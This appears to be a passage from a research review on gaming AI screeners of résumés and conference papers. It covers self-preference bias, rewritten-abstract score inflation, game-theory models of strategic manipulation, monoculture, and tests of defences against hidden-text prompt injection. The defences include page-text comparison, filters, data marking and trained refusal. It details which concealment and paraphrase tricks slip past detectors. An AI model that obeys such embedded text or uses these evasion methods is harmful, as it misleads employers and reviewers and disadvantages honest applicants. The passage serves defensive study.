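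Xu and colleagues define bias as the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. After statistical adjustment for writing features such as length and tone, the five largest models had biases of 67 to 82 percentage points. At 82 points, a model would choose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. Smaller models were less biased, and the smallest showed no clear preference for its own writing.

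The models' summaries might still have been better in ways the adjustments missed. For example, the models had just read the whole résumé and may have picked out more relevant facts than the applicant did. Xu and colleagues therefore recruited 18 people online to compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way still chose their own summaries over ones the human raters considered better, though each rater saw only 30 pairs. In another check, models polished the applicants' own summaries instead of writing new ones. The bias was weaker overall, but most models still preferred the version they had polished.

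Despite the study's title, the evidence that models prefer their own writing to other models' is weaker. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more than half the time. When Xu and colleagues controlled for quality using human ratings, none of the three models they tested significantly favoured its own summaries over another model's. In the main experiment, each model compared human summaries only with its own, so the bias may be a general preference for AI writing. If so, an applicant could benefit from it without knowing which model the employer uses.

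Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. The model shortlisted four of ten résumés, which described five people twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with a summary written by the model. Résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, and accounting was among the fields with the largest gaps. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because real applicants differ in more than their summaries.

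Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61, and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 from 79 to 30. Letting two small models vote alongside the main one reduced the bias further, to 30 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama 3.3. But Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the panel still chose good candidates. Small models that can hardly tell summaries apart would also reduce the bias, as would choosing at random.

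Changes in presentation can affect a ranking even when no applicant gains an unfair advantage. Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways, including an AI-polished version and one with scrambled formatting, in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. Six small open models compared pairs of candidates and changed 29 to 46 percent of their decisions when both résumés in a pair were altered in the same way. The most accurate model, which identified the stronger candidate in 78 percent of pairs, changed 30 percent of its decisions.

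Some of these changes corrected an earlier mistake, and Chen and Xiao did not report whether AI polish raised scores on average. But if scores are this unstable, an applicant who can test several versions has a good chance of finding one that scores higher than it deserves.

### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

Baumann and colleagues also respond to the objection that laundering simply makes papers better by arguing that a single AI reviewing system would push everyone towards the same style, even if each paper became clearer. This is a reasonable worry about science as a whole, but it does not settle whether any particular paper deserved its higher score.

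The ICLR review form used in these experiments had separate ratings for presentation, soundness (whether the evidence supports the claims) and contribution, which provide a better answer. If AI reviewers were rewarding clarity, the presentation rating should have risen the most. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that soundness and contribution rose more. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, changes in the overall score also mostly followed soundness and contribution more closely than presentation.

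An author accused of laundering could argue that the rewrite made a proof clear enough for a reviewer to see that it is correct, which would justify a higher soundness rating. This defence hardly applies when only the abstract has changed, because a better abstract might help a reader see why a result matters but cannot make the experiments sounder.

Li, Zhang and colleagues add that their new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals. They measured fluency by how well GPT-2 XL, an old language model, could predict each word. This is weak evidence because predictable writing isn't necessarily clear, and a precise technical sentence can be harder to predict than a vague one.

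A more direct test would have experts rate both versions without knowing which was which. Each expert should read only one version of a paper, since anyone who saw both could probably guess the test's purpose. They would rate soundness, contribution and clarity separately, and someone else would check for invented results. If the AI reviewer's score rose by a full point and the experts' by 0.2, most of the AI reviewer's increase would be due to gaming. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume in their formal definition of the method that experts would rate both versions about equally, but no experts read them.

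Such a test would need many reviews because experts disagree so much. If their scores for a typical paper had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.45 points would take about 175 reviews of each version. With 60 papers, that would mean about three experts for each version of each paper, or about 350 reviews in total.

Researchers could run a less expensive test with clear right answers by inserting known mistakes into papers, as AAAI's organisers did, and then having a model rewrite the text around them. Clearer writing should make the mistakes easier to find. If the AI reviewer gave the rewritten papers higher scores but found fewer of the mistakes, the rewriting would have made its reviews worse.

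## What theory predicts when applicants can adapt to the reviewer

Economists and computer scientists studied the gaming of exams, credit scores and search rankings long before AI reviewers existed. Much of their work starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies the law to AI reviews of papers, which may stop tracking quality once authors optimise for them, even if they track it at first. The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure gets, or who loses. Formal models give more definite answers, but AI reviewing only partly fits their assumptions.

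### A game between a reviewer and an applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-move game. A player called Jury first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. A second player, Contestant, who stands for all the applicants, sees the rule and may change each applicant's features at a cost. Jury wants its decisions to match what applicants deserved before any changes.

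An applicant with features x chooses new features y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y). Here f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing from x to y. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection. An applicant who would be rejected with features x switches to the accepted y with the lowest c(x, y) if that value is less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

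Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 40 more to secure a place. If the school publishes a cut-off of 100, every family that starts with 60 or more gets in. If it publishes a cut-off of 140, families with 100 or more buy what they need, the others don't buy any, and the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

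A reviewer that anticipates gaming can therefore sometimes undo it by raising its cut-off. But a deserving family with 100 books then has to buy 40 more that nobody will read. The higher cut-off also works only because every family is willing to buy the same number of books.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs are as simple as in the school example. They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was somewhat wrong. With more complicated costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be intractable, under a standard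 assumption in complexity theory.

### When a rule rewards work instead of gaming

Hardt and colleagues treat every change as gaming, but some changes are improvements, such as when the author adds the missing experiment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead applicants to improve their work instead of gaming the rule. In their main example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks and decides how much each counts.

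Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to a student's test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student gains more marks by cheating than by studying. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds 3, so the student studies.

Now suppose that an hour of studying adds only 1 mark to each. The student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left. No weighting of the two marks can then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a rule can induce one kind of effort only if no mixture of other activities does at least as well on every measure with less effort. A more complex formula doesn't help, because a weighted sum can induce any kind of effort that some rule rewarding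 higher marks can induce.

This suggests that adding criteria to a review form helps only if authors can't game all of them at once. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rewrote abstracts, ratings for soundness and contribution rose along with those for presentation. If a few minutes of rewriting raises every rating as much as a month of experiments would, no weighting of those ratings will give authors a reason to run the experiments.

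The theorem is probably too pessimistic about real authors, who care about more than acceptance. Rewriting may also stop raising the score after several rounds, when only new results would help, whereas the student can go on cheating at the same rate as studying. Even so, Yang and colleagues have reason to worry that authors will put less effort into research and more into repackaging it.

### A worked example

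A simple model shows how much a small gain in score can matter. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI reviewer's score equals quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation, and the top 25 percent of scores pass. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the cut-off is 5 + 0.674 × 1.41, or about 5.95.

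An applicant of average quality needs a lucky error of at least 0.95 to pass, which happens 17 percent of the time. If laundering raises this applicant's score by the average 0.45 points and no one else's score changes, an error of 0.50 is enough, and the chance of passing rises to 31 percent.

If everyone gains 0.45 points and the number of places is fixed, the cut-off rises to 6.40 and everyone's chances return to what they were. The reviewer selects exactly as well as before, and the applicants' effort gains them nothing, just as a flattering sentence stopped helping résumés once most candidates used it. But applicants still have a strong reason to continue, because an average applicant who is the only one to submit an original draft passes only 8 percent of the time.

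Applicants are unlikely to gain equally, because some refuse to game the reviewer and others have better tools. The table compares equal gains with two cases in which only half the applicants gain, regardless of their quality.

| Who gains | Cut-off | Average applicant who games | Average applicant who doesn't | Mean quality of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.95 | – | 17% | 5.90 |
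| Everyone, by 0.45 | 6.40 | 17% | – | 5.90 |
| Half, by 0.9 | 6.45 | 29% | 7% | 5.86 |
| Half, by 2 | 7.21 | 42% | 1% | 5.72 |

When half the applicants gain 0.9 points, the average gain is still 0.45, but selection gets worse because the score now partly reflects who gamed it. The average quality of those who pass falls only from 5.90 to 5.86, but an honest applicant of average quality is a quarter as likely to pass as an equally good applicant who games the score. An institution that checked only the quality of those it selected might therefore miss most of the harm. If the gain is 2 points, which some inserted text has exceeded, the reviewer loses about a fifth of its advantage over a lottery, which would select applicants with an average quality of 5.

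*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model. Each applicant has a natural level, which the reviewer wants to know, and a gaming ability. The observed score is the natural level plus an amount that grows with both the gaming ability and the weight the reviewer gives the score. Information is lost only because gaming ability varies between applicants; if it were the same for everyone, the reviewer could subtract its effect and recover each applicant's natural level.

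They recommend giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. In their numerical example, a reviewer who ignored gaming would give the score a weight of 1. One who kept re-estimating the weight as applicants adapted would settle at about 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59. Going slightly below 0.68 means using the score a little less well, but it also gives applicants less reason to game the score, which makes it more informative. The reviewer then has to keep the weight at 0.59, even though the cleaner data will appear to justify 0.74.

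This advice doesn't help a funder that ranks applicants by AI score alone, because shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves the ranking unchanged. It could help a conference that combines AI and human scores, because the conference could give the AI score less weight.

The damage also depends on which applicants game the reviewer. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, while well-prepared students may also have the best exam coaching. If weaker applicants gain more from gaming, selection suffers more than in the table. If stronger applicants gain more, gaming could even make the ranking more accurate, though it would still be unfair to applicants who don't do it.

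### Why secrecy helps little

Hardt and colleagues say that keeping an institution's rule secret is "not a robust solution" to gaming, because details leak and outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that secrecy can also backfire on the reviewer. Applicants in its model learn an approximate version of the hidden rule, for instance from friends' results, and adapt to that. Suppose the school keeps its cut-off of 140 books secret and parents believe it is 135. Families that start with 100 to 134 books buy just enough to reach 135, and those with 135 to 139 buy none. The school rejects all of them, although it would have admitted them all if it had published the cut-off. The parents' error of five books excludes deserving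 families across a range of 40, because people who adapt to a rule tend to do just enough to meet what they think it requires.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the reviewer's error rate the "price of opacity". They found that it could be large in tests on loan applications, where secrecy did the most harm to people with few social connections. But it can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces errors. Their comparison also assumes a reviewer whose rule already allows for gaming, as the 140-book cut-off does. If the rule doesn't, hiding it may still be better than publishing it.

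Applicants facing an AI reviewer don't need to learn from friends' results, because they can use a surrogate model to score as many drafts as they like. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in several reviewing models and with different review templates, so hiding the prompt may not protect an institution much. It helps somewhat, since rewritten abstracts succeeded less often when the final reviewer differed from the one used for practice. In the worked example, if only half of a 0.45-point gain carried over to the real reviewer, an average applicant would still pass 23 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. Selection gets worse when applicants' gains are unequal, and secrecy makes them less equal because some applicants have a better surrogate or a friend who has seen the prompt.

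In other models, including the one in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), applicants can also misunderstand the rule or how their efforts affect it. This is more realistic for AI reviewers, because even their operators can't write down exactly what the reviewers reward.

### When every reviewer makes the same mistakes

The examples so far have had one reviewer, but real applicants often face several. A mistake by one reviewer matters less if the others don't share it. Using the same algorithm everywhere, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, removes this protection.

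*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is better than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used human evaluators.

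This happens because the second firm to hire uses the same ranking as the first. If the algorithm has overrated its second choice, the second firm hires that person, whereas an independent evaluator might have noticed someone better. A firm that adopts the algorithm also picks a better candidate when it hires first, which leaves its rival a weaker pool. Each firm ignores this harm to the other. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than humans, the two effects can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

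Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the loss in the two-firm model is modest and arises only under particular conditions. They add that human evaluators also share biases, such as favouring attractive candidates, so replacing them loses less independence than the model assumes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

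Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture necessarily encourages gaming. One shared algorithm gives everyone a single target, but when firms use different algorithms, an applicant can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. As a remedy, they suggest combining many algorithms into one score. In their simulations, firms that shared such a combined score hired the best candidates, closely followed by firms with independent algorithms, while firms that shared a single ordinary algorithm did worse. Gaming one part of the combined score would raise the total only a little. This protection depends on the parts having different weaknesses, but a rewrite that scores better with one language model often scores better with another.

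In the worked example, shared errors reduce the benefit of using several reviewers. Suppose four reviewers score each applicant and the institution averages their scores. If their errors are independent, the average quality of those who pass rises from 5.90 to 6.14. If half the variance of each reviewer's error is common to all four, it rises only to 6.00, and even with a hundred such reviewers it would reach only 6.04.

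Weaknesses that the reviewers share also help the submitter. With the four partly correlated reviewers, an average applicant passes 14 percent of the time. Gaining 0.45 points with one reviewer raises this to 17 percent, and gaining 0.45 points with all four raises it to 30 percent.

### Similarity and accuracy in the ICLR 2026 reviews

Baumann and colleagues looked for signs of monoculture in all the ICLR 2026 reviews, using Emi's labels to identify the AI-generated ones. They measured how similar reviews of different papers were in meaning and language, on a scale where 1 means identical. Fully AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486 and the rest 0.467. The difference appeared in all 21 subject areas and was larger when they compared only the weaknesses and questions that reviewers listed.

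The difference is small, though, and about half of it disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of similar length. It was much larger in their simulation, where GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers were 37 percent more similar than human reviews. One stock question appeared in Claude's reviews of 22 percent of the papers. But the researchers gave every simulated reviewer the same instructions. In a sample of the real AI-generated reviews, which presumably came from many different prompts, the most common phrase appeared in under 1 percent. Similar wording is also weak evidence of similar judgment, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge.

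Scores are more direct evidence. On the 60 papers from the laundering experiment, two human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14 (0.18 across the whole conference), while GPT-5.1's and Claude's correlated at 0.49. Two accurate reviewers would also agree, so the models' agreement doesn't by itself count against them. The models' scores predicted a human reviewer's score about as well as another human's did (0.15).

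But if models and people agreed only because both were detecting the same quality, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.2 between the two models. The rest of the two models' agreement seems to come from something human reviewers don't share, which could be a common bias or a real merit that people overlook. Sixty papers are too few to measure it precisely.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted ICLR's decisions. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

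Part of this gap exists because many papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is less noisy. For the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751, a gap less than half as large. Combining all the reviews predicted decisions best, with an AUC of 0.884 on the larger set.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality. The people deciding had read these reviews, so a score could predict the outcome by influencing it. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, AI scores would predict decisions less well even if those scores were just as accurate. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, which suggested that different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

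The gap in AUC, which they present as a practical harm of monoculture, is weak evidence of one. In the two-firm model, the shared algorithm does harm even though it is more accurate than the humans. The ICLR figures suggest only that AI scores predict decisions less accurately, which could be true even if every AI reviewer made different mistakes. A better test would compare several reviews by the same model with several by different models, and measure how much each extra review improved the prediction.

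### Where the models fall short

Jury aims to match a true classification that exists before anyone games the rule. A school can eventually see which pupils succeed, and a bank can see which borrowers repay, but nobody has an agreed measure of how good a paper is. A conference therefore can't calculate how far to raise its cut-off, or tell whether raising it has worked.

Raising the cut-off also harms honest applicants in a way that Jury's goal of accuracy does not account for. In the school example, every deserving family was willing to buy the extra books. But an author who thinks it wrong to tune a paper to a machine may refuse to do it, however easy it is, and lose the place to a weaker paper.

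The models also usually treat the cost of gaming as fixed, but AI keeps lowering it. If books fell to half their price, parents would buy up to 80 extra, and a cut-off of 140 would let in families that started with 60. The school could raise the cut-off to 180, but if books became almost free, any family could reach any number and the school would learn nothing from the count. At 25 cents a paper, rewriting is already close to that point, unless there is also a risk of punishment, which audits can add.

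*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what falling costs could do when reviewers adapt too. In its model, authors write either exploratory papers or papers designed for acceptance, and reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of merit. Each group gradually shifts towards whichever choice currently benefits it more.

Suppose that acceptance is worth 10 units to an author, that careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 20 percentage points more often than papers designed for acceptance, and that hasty reviewers do the reverse. If both kinds of paper take the same effort to write, an author is better off designing a paper for acceptance once more than half of reviews are hasty. If AI reduces the effort of writing a designed paper by the equivalent of 1 unit, that threshold falls to a quarter. If the reduction is more than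 2 units, the author is better off designing for acceptance even when every review is careful.

When papers designed to pass review add to reviewers' workload, more reviewers rely on signs of merit that are quick to check, which makes such papers more likely to succeed. Under some conditions, the same rules can therefore lead to either of two stable outcomes, one with exploratory work and careful reviews and one with neither. Once a field has settled into the bad outcome, a small reform may fail because an author who switches to exploratory work alone still faces hasty reviewers, and a reviewer who takes more care than others does more work for little reward. But a large temporary effort, such as paying for careful reviews for several years, could move the field to the good outcome permanently.

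Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and don't claim to forecast any conference's behavior. The cycle depends on designed papers making reviewers busier, so hiring enough extra reviewers or making claims easier to check could break it. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models another response, in which an editor monitors reviewers who might let AI do their work and accepts more papers so that authors are no worse off. Neither model shows how close real conferences are to the bad outcome. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much hasty reviewing changes which papers succeed and how much heavier workloads increase hasty reviewing.

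## Tests of filters and safer ways to feed documents to a model

An employer or conference can compare each page as displayed with the text extracted from it, remove anything a human reader couldn't see, mark the rest as data rather than instructions, choose a model trained to ignore commands inside documents, and check the model's output. Researchers have tested tools for each of these steps, but seldom against submitters who knew which tool was in use.

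### Comparing the page with the text

One way to compare a document's extracted text with its visible page is to read the words in an image of the page and look for extracted words that are missing from the image. White type, tiny type and text behind a picture all show up as missing words, so the software doesn't need a separate rule for each. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that works this way. To save time, the tool first searches the extracted text for passages resembling ten stock phrases, most of them commands to a reviewer. It then reads only the parts of the page where those passages should appear.

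The tool found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, but many of those documents came from Google searches for the same sort of phrases, which makes the result less impressive. It raised only three false alarms in 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025 and took about 68 seconds per paper. ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none in the published versions. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

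A faster approach is to inspect the file's structure for features that let the visible page differ from the extracted text. Liu and Ming built a scanner that does this in under 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for reading page images. In 4,722 academic papers, it flagged possible hidden text in 0.11 percent and suspicious fonts in 6.8 percent. They checked 30 of the font warnings by hand and found nothing malicious. Most came from ordinary scientific typesetting software, so a conference that rejected papers on such warnings would punish honest authors. Liu and Ming recommend the scanner only for choosing which files need a closer look.

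Detectors that receive only the extracted text do much worse than those that also use the file's structure. In *CrackedPDFs*, Meta's PromptGuard caught a quarter of the manipulated files from their text alone, while a detector that also used the file's structure caught 971 of 973. The second detector wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, nearly all of which closely resembled manipulated ones. But every file was a single computer-generated page, and the detector performed poorly on some unfamiliar tricks. When the hidden message was an acrostic, it gave the manipulated file a higher suspicion score than its harmless counterpart only 42 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

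### The two hireEZ detectors

The text that job applicants hide is mostly lists of skills, which a search for stock commands would miss. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two detectors that look for hidden text regardless of its wording.

The first, which they used to count manipulated résumés, applies rules to flag very small type, text almost the same colour as its background, and text that leaves almost no ink on the rendered page. Only about 2 percent of résumés contain such text. A language model, GPT-5 in the tests, then reads the flagged excerpts and decides whether someone hid them on purpose or whether they are accidents, such as fragments of a watermark. Because most résumés never reach the model, the average cost is about $0.0001 a file.

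The second detector gives a vision model images of all the pages and the full extracted text. The model looks for words in the text that are missing from the images and assesses whether they seem to have been hidden deliberately. This can catch tricks that no rule covers, but the model sometimes flags plainly visible text as hidden. The detector also costs $0.0134 a file and takes 25 seconds, compared with 1.35 seconds for the rules.

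Only 62,029 of the 83,277 résumés in the newer set got valid results from both detectors, largely because very long résumés often exceeded the vision model's time limit. If an employer let unchecked files through, applicants could easily evade the vision detector by submitting a longer résumé.

To estimate precision, the share of flagged résumés that were truly manipulated, Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand.

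| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Truly manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision model only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector flagged 793 résumés. If the samples were typical, all 517 that both detectors flagged were real cases, and 60 percent of the other 276 were too. That makes about 683 real cases, or a precision of 86.1 percent. The same calculation gives the vision detector 558 real cases out of 602, or 92.7 percent. These figures depend on the checkers' judgment of what an applicant intended, which nobody could confirm with the applicants.

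Recall, the share of manipulated résumés that a detector flags, is much less certain, because nobody knows how many both detectors missed. If the two made their mistakes independently, the overlap in what they flagged would imply that both missed only about 13, and the rule-based detector's recall would be about 93 percent.

But both detectors look for text that is invisible on the page, so a hiding method that defeats one may well defeat the other. The clean sample of 100 can't rule out that 1 percent of the résumés both detectors cleared contained hidden text. In that case, both would have missed more than 600 résumés, and the rule-based detector's recall would be only about 51 percent.

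### Why rare manipulation is hard to flag

A detector's precision depends on how common manipulation is as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 résumés, 100 of them manipulated, and uses a detector that catches 87 percent of the manipulated ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 87 manipulated résumés and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the flagged résumés would be honest. If half the résumés were manipulated, about 95 percent of those flagged by the same detector would be manipulated.

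Only about one in a hundred résumés is actually manipulated, so a useful detector must flag almost no honest ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their rule-based detector wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 percent of honest résumés, which kept its precision above 80 percent.

They also tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of them manipulated. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the manipulated résumés but also flagged about 9,600 of the 9,900 honest ones, for a recall of 87 percent and a precision of 0.9 percent. The rarity of manipulation doesn't fully explain the low precision. DataSentinel flagged honest résumés at a higher rate than manipulated ones, so a résumé it cleared was more likely to be manipulated than one it flagged.

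The other two wrongly flagged far fewer honest résumés but missed nearly all the manipulated ones. PromptArmor caught seven manipulated résumés and wrongly flagged about five honest ones, while PromptGuard caught five and wrongly flagged about six. Both look mainly for commands, which most of the hidden text didn't contain. Once software has extracted the text, a hidden list of accounting packages looks just like a visible one, so a detector needs information about the page to tell them apart.

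This test can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are. Both detectors had already flagged all 100 of the manipulated résumés used in it, so neither could have missed any.

### Removing what people can't see

Software that removes hidden text doesn't have to decide whether anyone meant to cheat. If it removes a stray white watermark from an honest applicant's document, the applicant loses nothing that a recruiter would have seen, so the mistake does much less harm than a false accusation.

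The most thorough method is to give the model images of the pages and no extracted text, but every page has to be handled this way. The web service that withheld the extracted text for short PDFs blocked all 25 of Liu and Ming's mismatches in files of up to 80 pages. When they put the same material at the end of a 120-page file, 21 of the 25 got through. They suspect the service changed methods to save money, since processing images costs more as documents get longer. The service did not tell users about the change.

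Filters that clean the extracted text work less consistently. OpenDataLoader, a PDF tool with a built-in filter, removed near-zero-size text and text in layers that were switched off, but it let through white text and text positioned off the page. The Chinese service Kimi blocked many hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters on the same line as visible words. Neither reliably handled files whose stored text differed from the words displayed on the page, because such files contain no hidden passage to remove.

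### Marking the document as data

A filter may miss a command, or the command may be in plain view, so operators can also mark the document to make the model more likely to treat it as material to judge. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) compares three ways to do this: putting special characters before and after the document, inserting a marker throughout the text, and encoding the whole document so that the model has to decode it.

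Marking the start and end of a document with special characters helped somewhat, though a submitter who learned the characters could insert a fake ending. Placing markers throughout the text helped more. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, encoding the document reduced the success rate of injected commands to zero or nearly zero in tests of summarising and answering questions, but this method requires a model that can decode the document without mistakes.

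Marking can also add a lot of computation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, which works mainly by breaking up the words of a command. It roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text. The increase matters little when that text is one email in a long conversation, but a paper makes up nearly all of an AI reviewer's input, so the whole input would roughly double.

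*ResumeShield* includes a benchmark and an open-source defence that combines filters with marking. The filters remove text that a browser wouldn't display, clean up invisible and lookalike characters, and delete phrases that resemble commands. The defence then encloses the résumé between reserved markers, removes any copies of those markers from the résumé, and tells the model never to follow instructions between them.

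The benchmark contains 104 synthetic documents, 72 of them with inserted commands. It covers nine ways of delivering the commands, eight that use concealment or disguised characters and one that uses plain visible text. The detector flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated documents (recall 0.944) and none of the 32 clean ones (precision 1.000). It caught all 36 insertions with familiar wording and 32 of the 36 that paraphrased a command to get past the filter (recall 0.889).

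The four misses were all paraphrases in plain view. The detector caught every concealed paraphrase because the concealment itself was suspicious. An applicant who inserts a visible command may get it past the detector, but a recruiter can read it. Visible self-praise avoids this problem because it looks normal on a résumé.

The perfect precision is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real hiring. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest résumés, a sample of 32 clean ones would still produce no false alarms about a fifth of the time. At that error rate, if one résumé in a hundred were manipulated, most of the detector's flags would be wrong. The documents were also short web pages, and the first version of the software doesn't handle PDFs.

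The benchmark's results on marking are even weaker evidence. The filters alone left 16.7 percent of the insertions effective, while marking alone left none. But the test used a simple program as the reviewer instead of a language model. The program was written to obey commands outside the markers and ignore commands inside them, so marking was certain to succeed. A real model might still obey some of the marked commands, as *ResumeShield* acknowledges.

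Marking a document as data, even perfectly, wouldn't protect against false claims in hidden text. If an applicant hides an invented skill in an application, the model will treat it as data, as the operator intends, and count it as a qualification. Only removing the hidden text or verifying the claim would help.

### Training the model to ignore embedded commands

Developers can also train a model to distinguish instructions from the documents it processes. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes an early example, StruQ, which marks data with a special separator and trains the model to respect it. Most employers can't do this themselves because they use a model that another company runs.

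Mu and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 general examples that had nothing to do with hiring. Each contained a task and some text, and the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into the text. The model learned to point out the inserted instruction without following it. Most of these instructions were harmless requests, so the model had to notice that they were out of place rather than malicious.

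They compared this training with a one-sentence warning telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The table shows how often each kind of inserted text still raised a candidate's rating.

| Inserted text | No defence | Warning | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct orders | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
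| Relaxed job requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |

The warning did almost nothing against text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements, and this text still worked two times in five when both defences were used together. The results for invented experience and keywords are probably too optimistic, because the inserted text was labelled as hidden.

The benefit of a warning also varies greatly between models, so an employer can't assume that what worked for one will work for another. In the wider comparison, a warning cut the success of the relaxed requirements from 97.5 to 44.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 81 to 78 percent with a small Qwen model that didn't reason before answering.

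Both defences also lowered the ratings of candidates who had inserted nothing. Without a defence, the model rated 46.2 percent of them a potential or strong match. The share fell to 33.7 percent with the warning, 35.9 percent with training and 26.8 percent with both. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from the model rating everyone more harshly. An employer who adopted both defences would lose more than two-fifths of the honest candidates it would otherwise have considered, which seems a large loss when only about one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text.

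Operators could also monitor a model's internal activity. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, found that models represent instructions and data differently, and used the difference to detect injected commands. If this holds up in AI reviewers, operators might catch a command even when the model's answer gives no sign of it. The method would not obviously help with invented skills, which contain no instruction to detect.

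### Checking the output

An AI reviewer can also report suspicious text along with its score. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 manipulated papers, using DeepSeek as the reviewer. DeepSeek reported 99 of the insertions, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that the clean papers received.

The average hid large errors in both directions. Twenty-five papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their clean versions, while 17 scored more than 1.5 points below. The reviewer had detected the manipulation but either still gave the paper a higher score or marked it down as a penalty. A score lowered as a penalty is useless as a measure of the science, even if some editors might think it fair.

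Separating detection from scoring worked better. One model searched for inserted text, software removed what it found, and DeepSeek then scored the cleaned paper. The detector initially found only 88 percent of the insertions, but it found 97 percent when Zhou and colleagues told it to act as a reviewer. The average score was 7.14, only three papers remained inflated by more than 1.5 points, and none lost that much. These results cover only manipulated papers, so they don't show how often the detector would flag an honest paper.

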